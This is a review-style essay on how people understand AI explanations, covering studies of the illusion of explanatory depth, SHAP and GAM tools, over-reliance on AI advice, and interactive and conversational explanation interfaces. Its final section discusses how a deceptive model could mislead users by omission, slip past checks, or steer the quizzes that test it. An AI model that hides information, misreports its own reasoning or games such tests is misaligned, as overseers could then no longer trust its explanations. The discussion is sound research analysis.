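When Ruth read her path through the bank's table and opened a fourth account, she thought she knew why the bank had refused her. If the bank had asked whether its explanation was clear, she would probably have said yes. Many studies of explanations rely on people's ratings of their own understanding, because collecting ratings is easier than testing people. But the ratings are useful only if people can tell when they have misunderstood, which they often can't do.

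### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they understand how something works in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. People rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (capital cities), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta).

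*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible cause, which is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing what happens inside it. People may also think they understand a whole system because they can name its parts. An explanation of an AI model could easily encourage this second mistake. Ruth knows what debts and late payments are, so a list of them with a number beside each looks familiar, even if she doesn't know how the model combines them.

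People who rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something haven't necessarily found a gap in their knowledge of that particular thing. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which people tried to explain one thing and then re-rated their understanding of several. After trying to explain how a zip works, for example, people also said they knew less about how snow forms. People often give lower ratings the second time even if nothing has happened in between. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that rates twice without explaining anything, or a test of what people know.

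### Loan predictions, one borrower at a time

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people who read AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on an imaginary website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time in a table like a spreadsheet, with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees.

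The explanations came from SHAP, which takes the difference between one prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. The average predicted risk was 32%, and for one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the prediction by seven percentage points. Red cells in the table marked inputs that raised the risk, and blue cells marked inputs that lowered it. Participants could also call up new requests, or invent a borrower and see what the model predicted. The model used seven inputs with two to four possible values each, so there were only 384 kinds of borrower.

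Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, did the study with a moderator watching by video. Another 107, all with degrees, did it alone through a crowdsourcing website. The table shows their average ratings of their own understanding, from 1 to 7.

| When they rated themselves | With a moderator | Alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
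| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked participants to predict which of five risk bands the model would assign to a borrower, and two asked them to pick the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the other group 2.66, while guessing would give about 1.9. These scores slightly understate their understanding, because an answer in the neighbouring band counted as wrong. On average, people were just over one band away from the right answer, compared with 1.7 bands for guessing.

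The moderated group became less confident as soon as they had to write an explanation, as in Rozenblit and Keil's studies. The people working alone hardly changed their ratings until they saw their results. They had spent about four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with ten for the moderated group. Chromik and colleagues conclude that writing an explanation corrects people's confidence only if they are willing to put in the effort.

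It is less certain that the illusion of explanatory depth accounts for all of this. The people working alone gave almost the same rating three times before their final drop, so the drop was not just the usual effect of rating twice. But they had just learned that they had failed most of a test, and anyone who expected to do better would have lowered their rating. The moderated group's earlier drop fits the illusion more closely, though no comparison group rated twice without writing anything. Everyone who took the test had also seen explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations taught them.

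In the last row of the table, participants rated their understanding lowest, although they probably knew more about the model than at any earlier point. By then, they had seen the model's actual predictions next to their own, with an explanation of each. This is a problem for anyone who uses ratings to measure comprehension.

Six participants thought aloud, and their comments show how correct local explanations led to false beliefs about the whole model. They looked for rules of thumb to cover everything they had seen. One rule was that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, which left out the effect of other inputs such as gender. Some participants assumed that an input must always affect the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't.

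### Data scientists and their own tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied people who build models for a living. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems that came up in their work. They then built six of these problems into an exercise that used 1994 American census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

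Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model and answered questions about them. Five had SHAP, and the other six had InterpretML, a program that displays a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM gives each input its own curve and adds the results, so people can look at each curve separately. Everyone received a printed tutorial.

| Problem | What there was to notice | Noticed by |
| --- | --- | --- |
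| Missing values | A tenth of the high earners had their age changed to 38, which made predictions jump at that age | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal employee", "federal worker" and "federal govt" were the same thing | 1 of 11 |
| Repeated information | Two columns both recorded education, so each seemed less important | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Working hours came in blocks such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
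| Old data | A model trained on data from 1994 might not work now | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Twenty mistakes are not enough to show how to improve a model | 8 of 11 |

On average, each person noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. The last two problems, which most people noticed, call for general experience more than careful reading of the displays. On the other four, the group scored 11 out of a possible 44. Yet their average confidence that they understood the displays was 5.6 out of 7.

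Some participants explained away the oddities. One saw the jump at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, got the same pattern as SHAP and took the match as confirmation. But the error was in the data, so both methods were bound to reproduce it.

Several people trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that belief in a source's authority can make a shallow explanation seem deep. This is a conjecture, but it fits the participant who admitted they didn't fully understand SHAP's numbers and assumed there must be a reason for showing them.

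Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning, using the same data and models but with fixed displays that people couldn't explore. For about half of the participants, the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important.

One axis in every display showed a score for how much an input contributed to the prediction. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what this score meant in the display for a single person, and only 1.9% could in each of the other two kinds of display. About half didn't understand it at all, and many of these thought it was the model's prediction or the person's actual income group.

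The rearranged displays made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to put the model into use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready. One person who had seen the genuine displays thought the model was right to predict higher earnings for widowed people because they were more likely to inherit assets. But inherited wealth wouldn't explain a high salary.

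The survey also contains some evidence in favour of ratings. People who were more confident that they understood the displays read them more accurately. The correlation was 0.49, so confidence accounted for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy. That makes it a rough guide to how accurate a group is, but a poor way to judge any one person. More experienced people were more accurate and slightly more doubtful about the model. The correlations behind the link between experience and doubt were only −0.17 and −0.27, though Kaur and colleagues call it strong.

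Neither the exercise nor the survey had a group without tools, so the tools could still have been better than nothing. A later experiment makes this less likely. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 machine-learning practitioners with and without access to interpretability tools. Those with the tools spent about a fifth as long on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. Perhaps having a chart that seemed to answer the question kept people from examining the data themselves.

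### Predicting the AI or making the decision

Simulation questions are better evidence of comprehension than ratings, but people have to study the explanation to answer them. At work, people can accept the AI's advice and ignore the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments using photographs of meals. Participants predicted the AI's answers in one and made their own decisions with its advice in the other.

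Both experiments used a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained each answer with either four pictures of meals it had classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's advice with explanations (each saw both kinds), 19 had only the advice and 18 had no AI.

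| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people who predicted the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people who made the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Accuracy did not differ between the two formats in the prediction task, but it differed greatly when people made their own decisions and the AI was wrong. People who made their own decisions preferred the format with which they made more mistakes. A designer who asked for preferences after the prediction task would only by luck have chosen the safer format.

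Buçinca and colleagues think that effort explains the reversal. People found the ingredient lists more demanding than the pictures, so they preferred the pictures when they had to work through the explanation. Otherwise, they may have skipped the lists and assumed that an AI with such detailed reasons was competent. Pictures can also make some mistakes obvious. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the person could compare the churros with the meals that the AI had classed as similar.

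In a third study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the pictures. The researchers suspect that talking made them pay attention to the explanations, as predicting had. But most of the 11 were graduate students, who may have had different preferences from the online workers anyway.

Explanations still helped overall. People with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those with advice alone and 46% for those without the AI. But anyone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, so people with explanations did no better than the AI alone. Buçinca and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people and an AI together did worse than the AI alone.

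The choice of format also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Based on the percentages in the table, pictures lead to more correct decisions overall than ingredient lists only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in six. That threshold is rough, because the small advantage of ingredient lists when the AI was right could be due to chance. But when the AI is rarely wrong, a format can have a higher average score even if it makes mistakes harder to catch.

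The earlier experiments on trees and rules mostly used questions that required people to consult the explanation, so they measured what readers could do when they tried. A loan officer who can press "refuse" without consulting the explanation may not try. In the study of apartment prices, people who could see inside the model predicted its outputs well but still missed its mistakes.

### Longer answers, more confidence

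When a language model explains an answer, readers can become more confident just because the explanation is longer. Smyth (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, reports experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions that compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. Two measures describe the difference:

- The calibration gap is the difference between the two levels of confidence. If a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right and readers give it 80%, the gap is 20 points.
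- The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A long explanation from a person may be some evidence of care because it takes time to write, but a language model can produce three fluent paragraphs for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

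Changing the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps, because the model's probabilities contain information that its usual wording leaves out. But the improvement depends on those probabilities being reasonably accurate. If the model gave a wrong answer a high probability, the new wording would make that answer even more convincing. The new wording helps readers judge how far to rely on an answer, but it doesn't explain how the model reached it.

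### When it pays to check

Explanations could do harm if they raise confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

This can still raise average accuracy. Suppose an AI answers yes/no questions and is right 80% of the time, and explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer. Over 100 decisions, people will accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. Their accuracy rises by six points, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The bank could get the same improvement by telling its staff to trust the AI more.

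In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos (2022) argues that explanations can sometimes reduce over-reliance, while accepting that earlier studies had not found this effect. On this account, people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of doing the task against those of relying on the AI.

A simplified version shows how this could work. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong and v the value of a right answer over a wrong one. If checking always reveals a mistake, it is worth doing when it costs less than p × v. Without an explanation, checking means doing the whole task oneself. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if

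cost of checking with the explanation < p × v < cost of doing the task

For example, suppose the advice is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50p. Checking the advice is then worth up to 10p of effort. If the task takes 30p of effort and checking the advice with the explanation takes 5p, people should use the explanation and catch the mistakes. If checking takes 15p instead, they should accept the advice without reading the explanation. And if the task takes only 3p, they will do it themselves, with or without an explanation.

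Vasconcelos tested the theory in five studies in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The first study varied the difficulty of the task, the second and third the difficulty of the explanation, and the fourth the payment. All three factors affected over-reliance, and in some conditions explanations reduced it. The fifth study measured how much people valued different explanations, using a method adapted from psychology in which people choose between an easy task for less money and a harder one for more.

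These results are compatible with Bansal's. If the explanations in earlier studies were about as hard to check as the tasks themselves, people had little reason to use them, but their presence could still have made the AI seem more trustworthy. The theory also gives another reason to worry about confidence, because people rarely know p. If a long or impressive explanation makes them underestimate it, they will check less often than they should.

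A maze is an unusually good case for explanations, because anyone can follow a marked route and see whether it hits a wall. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions when people can use them to verify the AI's answer. Many explanations of AI models can't be used this way. RENTT's exact list of input contributions can show a loan officer how a network calculated Ruth's score, but not whether she would repay the loan. To check that, the officer would have to assess her application from scratch, so the explanation saves almost no work.

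Like Claude's account of its addition, an explanation can be useful for checking an answer without accurately describing how the model produced it. That may be enough for a loan officer, but a bank's auditors also need the explanation to be faithful, because they have to predict what the model will do with next year's applicants.

A quick check doesn't help if nobody thinks to make it. The data scientists who saw predictions jump at age 38 could have looked at the ages in the data in about a minute, but seven of the 11 raised no doubts about the jump and, as far as they knew, had nothing to check. Making the check easier would not have helped those seven much. This is one reason some designers make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

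## Interfaces that let readers ask for what they need

Making people commit to an answer gives them a reason to consult an explanation, but they still have to find the part they need, and few need all of it. Ruth wants to know what would get her a loan, while an inspector may want every rule under which the bank refuses self-employed people. An interface can store the whole explanation and show each reader only what they ask for.

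A designer who offers only one explanation must give up some completeness to keep it simple. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) argues that readers can have both simplicity and completeness if they can request explanations when they need them. Labarta and colleagues call an explanation interactive when users' actions can change which model or explanation they see, compare or test. The interface can do this by revealing detail in steps, letting users search a large structure, or answering questions in conversation.

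### Opening a tree one branch at a time

Several programs, including BaobabView (2011) and TimberTrek (2022), let people explore decision trees on a screen. *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) describes another, which builds a surrogate tree and lets the user open and close its branches.

The user first picks a dataset, a model and a maximum depth. The tree appears as pie charts joined by lines. A bigger chart means more cases reach that node, and its slices show how those cases divide between the outcomes. Pointing at a node shows its rule, number of cases and fidelity. Clicking on it closes everything below, so that the node becomes a leaf. Two bars in the corner show how much of the original tree is still open and how often the tree agrees with the model. The user can also choose a level of fidelity with a slider, and the program cuts the tree to match.

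When a user closes a branch in this program, a single answer replaces it, so some cases now get the wrong result. If the program only hid the branch, everything left on the screen would still be true. Catlett's pruned trees have the same kind of loss, but here the user sees the loss immediately and can reopen the branch.

The table shows how the size of the tree affected its fidelity to a neural network trained on credit-risk data from FICO.

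| Maximum depth | Nodes | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 101 | 94.2% |
| 8 | 203 | 97.7% |
| 10 | 291 | 99.3% |
| 12 | 319 | 99.9% |
| 14 | 325 | 100.0% |

The tree's first 101 nodes reproduce the network's answer in 94.2% of cases, and the other 224 cover the remaining 5.8%. Most readers could therefore start with the smaller tree, as long as they can find out whether their own case is an exception. Each node's fidelity helps with this by showing where the tree is unreliable. The full tree's 100% fidelity may be less impressive than it looks, because Di Castro and Bertini don't mention testing the tree on new cases, and a tree that keeps growing can often fit the examples it learned from perfectly.

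Showing detail in steps also depends on the reader opening the right branch. Suppose the bank's original table first showed Ruth only that the bank usually refuses people with debts above 40% of income, and hid tests 4 and 5 until she opened them. She might stop there and never learn that her accounts mattered.

Di Castro and Bertini tested their program with five people, all with extensive experience of machine learning. All five answered the practice questions about a simple dataset correctly. With the FICO data, two of them spent almost an hour exploring and drew many conclusions about how the inputs related to the predictions. This shows that experts can use the program, but Di Castro and Bertini did not compare it with a printed tree or a list of rules on the same task, which they say they want to do.

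Another way to explain in steps is to teach a general rule first and the exceptions later. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, give an example from earlier work on house prices, in which each extra thousand square feet adds $63,000 to the price of a small house but $240,000 to that of a large one. A reader who knows the first figure needs to learn only that large houses add another $177,000. Wang and colleagues extend this to pairs of related models, using the formula

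new weights = A × old weights + b

where the weights say how much each input counts, A rescales or recombines them, and b adds to them. The training favours versions of A and b that contain few changes, so that readers have less to remember.

They tested the idea on predictions of heart disease and diabetes, and on two sizes of air-pollution particle. People who learned the second explanation as a set of changes to the first understood the second model best and remembered more about what influenced it. They had a higher cognitive load than people given other explanations, but explaining in steps may be worth the extra effort.

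### Searching for an answer

Di Castro and Bertini's program displays a table next to the tree, with a row for each leaf and a column for each input. A box in each cell marks the range of values that the rule allows. A reader can see how the model uses debt by reading down one column instead of searching the whole tree for debt tests. The table also merges repeated tests, as Souza and colleagues recommend.

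If every test has two branches, the tree with 325 nodes has 163 leaves, so the table has 163 rows, which is still a lot to read. A program could show only the rows that match a question, such as the ones that approve people with debts above 40% of income. The computer would then do the searching that makes counterfactual questions about a tree so slow for people to answer, and the size of the tree would matter much less.

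Interactive programs also have to be fast. Labarta and colleagues cite research suggesting that a system must respond within about a second to avoid interrupting the user's train of thought. RENTT produces exact local explanations well within that limit, so a program could still usefully search an exact tree that is far too large for a person to read.

A correct answer doesn't help if the reader has asked the wrong question. Suppose the bank gives Ruth a form where she can change her details and see the new result. She raises her number of accounts in good standing from three to four, leaves their average age at six years, and gets "approve". The answer is correct for the details she entered, but opening a new account would also lower the average age, and she needed to know that to ask the right question. She would have avoided the mistake if the form had let her enter each account's opening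 date and had calculated the average from those.

Cheng and colleagues found in 2019 that interactive explanations improved people's understanding of an algorithm but took more time. The extra time might be a drawback of the interactive controls or part of why people learned more.

### Asking questions in conversation

To use forms and tables, readers must know which control answers their question. Slack and colleagues' TalkToModel (2023) lets people ask about a model in ordinary language. A study by He and colleagues compared this kind of interface with a dashboard, where users choose explanations from a screen of charts and controls. The 306 participants used 11 facts about each loan applicant and advice from an AI system to decide whether the applicant was creditworthy.

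The conversational interface could answer these questions:

| Question | What the user gets |
| --- | --- |
| How does this input affect creditworthiness in general? | A graph of the prediction as the input varies |
| Which inputs mattered most here? | A chart of each input's importance |
| What is the smallest change that would switch the prediction? | A description of the change |
| What would happen with different details? | A prediction for the new details |
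| Which steps led to this prediction? | A path through a decision tree |

The researchers also tried a more flexible version, in which a language model handled the conversation and put the results of these methods into words.

Compared with the dashboard, conversation gave people a somewhat better understanding of the AI system and made them trust it more. But people relied too heavily on the AI with both interfaces, and the language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect that people had an illusion of explanatory depth, which the language model's more plausible wording strengthened. That would fit Smyth's results on longer answers, but it remains a conjecture, because a fluent answer could also raise trust without making people think they understand the system.

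This happened even though everyone had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested measures like this in 2021 and called them cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think before accepting advice. He and colleagues report that Buçinca's team found these measures can reduce over-reliance.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Everyone in the loan study committed to an answer first, so the study can't show how much worse over-reliance would have been if they hadn't. But it shows that committing first is not enough to prevent over-reliance. Someone who has already chosen "creditworthy" can still change their mind after a persuasive conversation with a system that is wrong.

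### What DARPA's teams learned

At least two teams in DARPA's programme concluded that displaying an explanation was not enough. One team worked on programs that answer questions about pictures. In *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium*, Ferguson, Batra and colleagues (2021) write that heat maps and lists of features helped people judge how good a program was overall, but only slightly improved their predictions of whether it would get a particular question right.

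The team also wrote a short global explanation of when the program succeeded. For example, the program was almost always right if the answer was a sport or an animal, and almost always wrong if it had to read letters or numbers. People who had this explanation correctly predicted whether the program would succeed 63.9% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those without it, with about 200 people in each group. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, even though the rules were easy to read.

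Ferguson and colleagues conclude that explanations become considerably more useful when people can explore or edit them. For example, a navigation program could show someone several routes it might take and let them pick the best one. The person can then use the explanation to control the program as well as understand it. But the researchers say their work on choosing routes, and on correcting a program that identifies aircraft, is still at an early stage, so they don't yet have enough evidence for this conclusion.

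In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University describe a program that plays a strategy game by searching a tree of possible moves and replies. They had a problem much like that of the exact decision trees: the full search tree is a complete and correct explanation of each decision, but it was so big that they struggled to display it. After several attempts, they settled on an interface in which people watch a replay, stop at any decision, and open a diagram that branches from that moment into some of the actions the program considered.

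They compared this with a program that couldn't predict future states of the game, so its diagram was only one level deep. Each group had 11 students.

| What people said about the program's reasoning, based on the explanation | One level | Search tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observations | 7 | 23 |
| Inferences | 9 | 16 |
| Reports of flaws or confusion | 4 | 9 |
| People who made at least one such statement | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

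The larger explanation gave people more to talk about, which may account for some of the difference. These counts also don't show whether the inferences were right.

While watching participants, Dodge and colleagues realised that people were putting much of their effort into working out *how* to assess the program. They had a diagram full of information but no procedure for using it. The researchers therefore adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. The interface takes people through the same questions every few rounds:

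1. What do you think should happen in the next three rounds?
2. What actually happened?
3. Why did it happen that way?
4. Having seen the explanation, why do you think the program did what it did?
5. What would you change about its decisions?

In a later experiment, experienced players looked for ten flaws in the program's reasoning. All of them had the same explanations, but one group also had the review questions. That group reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the other group. Since there were only ten flaws, some of the 13.2 must have been repeats or false alarms. But the group with the questions also found more of the real flaws, and a larger share of its reports was correct.

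The first question makes people commit to a prediction, as in Buçinca's work. Dodge and colleagues did not test that question separately, so the benefit could come from any of the questions or from the extra thinking they all require. Still, the study is good evidence that an interface can help by giving readers a routine for using an explanation, even when the explanation stays the same.

The programme's overall conclusions say less about interfaces. One of its leaders, Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, counts 12,700 participants in its user studies, 10,800 of whom worked without supervision. He lists several lessons from them:

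- People prefer an AI system that explains its decisions.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and especially in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse.

The second lesson fits Vasconcelos's theory of when people bother to check. The third is harder to reconcile with the apartment-price study, in which seeing inside the model made people worse at correcting its mistakes on unusual apartments. Turek cites a report from May 2019, about halfway through the programme. His summary doesn't separate the results by type of interface, so it can't show whether an interactive design would have changed either result.

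Most explanation interfaces still aren't interactive. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, describes static explanations as predominant. It bases this on two earlier reviews, one covering 53 publications about explanation interfaces. Labarta and colleagues (2026) likewise describe much of the previous work as static displays, such as heat maps, examples and summaries of concepts. Neither statement gives the share of user studies that tested an interactive system. If static designs dominate, much of what researchers know about explanations comes from readers who could not ask follow-up questions.

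### A model that teaches its user

The interfaces described so far leave readers to decide what to open or ask. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should take some of this initiative. In agentic interpretability, the model helps a person understand it through a long conversation. It keeps track of what the person knows and has misunderstood, and offers explanations they didn't think to request. The person should then be better able to predict what the model will do.

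Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as tracing a model's internal circuits, which don't need the model's cooperation. Their own approach could help someone like Ruth. If she told the bank's system that she was about to open a fourth account, it could warn her about the average age. The form and the table can't do this because they don't take her plans into account.

Kim and colleagues also imagine a chess tutor based on AlphaZero. If the tutor noticed that a player understood sacrifices but struggled with complex positions, it could set puzzles just beyond the player's ability and answer questions about them. The grandmasters in Schut's study had only AlphaZero's moves to learn from. All the examples in Kim and colleagues' paper are hypothetical, though, and they report no experiment on whether people learn more this way.

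The main objection is that the model then selects what the person learns. Someone exploring a tree can see which branches are closed and open them, but a conversation doesn't show what the model left out. The people in Kulesza's music study were bad at noticing gaps even in explanations on paper. A model could therefore hide something by leaving it out, without saying anything false.

Kim and colleagues accept much of this. They say their approach gives up some completeness and could miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, so inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work. They defend developing it now by saying that most advanced models don't yet show severe and overt deception.

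An honest model could also choose badly. It might take Ruth for a beginner and leave out an exception that applies to her. Kim and colleagues note that a model's assumptions about its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and undesirable ways. A model may also be unable to explain itself correctly, as when Claude described the school method of addition instead of its own. Kim and colleagues agree that models often can't correctly explain why they behave as they do, and hope that people and models can work out the reasons together. For example, a person could suggest a new input, ask the model to predict its response, and then test the prediction.

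For deceptive models, they suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers would alter the model's internal activity during the conversation and compare its account of what changed with their own measurements. To avoid being caught, a lying model would have to keep its account consistent with evidence it didn't control. Researchers could use this method to check the model's explanations, but Ruth has no access to the inside of the bank's model and would have to rely on someone else's check.

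A conversation also leaves no shared diagram or list of rules for other people to criticise. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. This would let an inspector see what the model had told Ruth, but the report may leave out the same things the model left out of the conversation.

Kim and colleagues suggest measuring what people have learned by asking them to predict the model's behaviour or judgments on new examples. This is the simulation task again, but the experiment is harder because each person's replies determine what the model says next, so no two people receive quite the same explanation. Kim and colleagues also suggest using other language models in place of people during development because this is quick and cheap. But the fluent answers that misled people in the loan study might not mislead these models, so a design could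 pass these tests and still cause over-reliance.

They also imagine the model writing quizzes to find gaps in the person's understanding. That could work well for teaching, but the final test should use examples that someone else chose. Otherwise, a model that avoided a topic in its lessons could also avoid it in the test.
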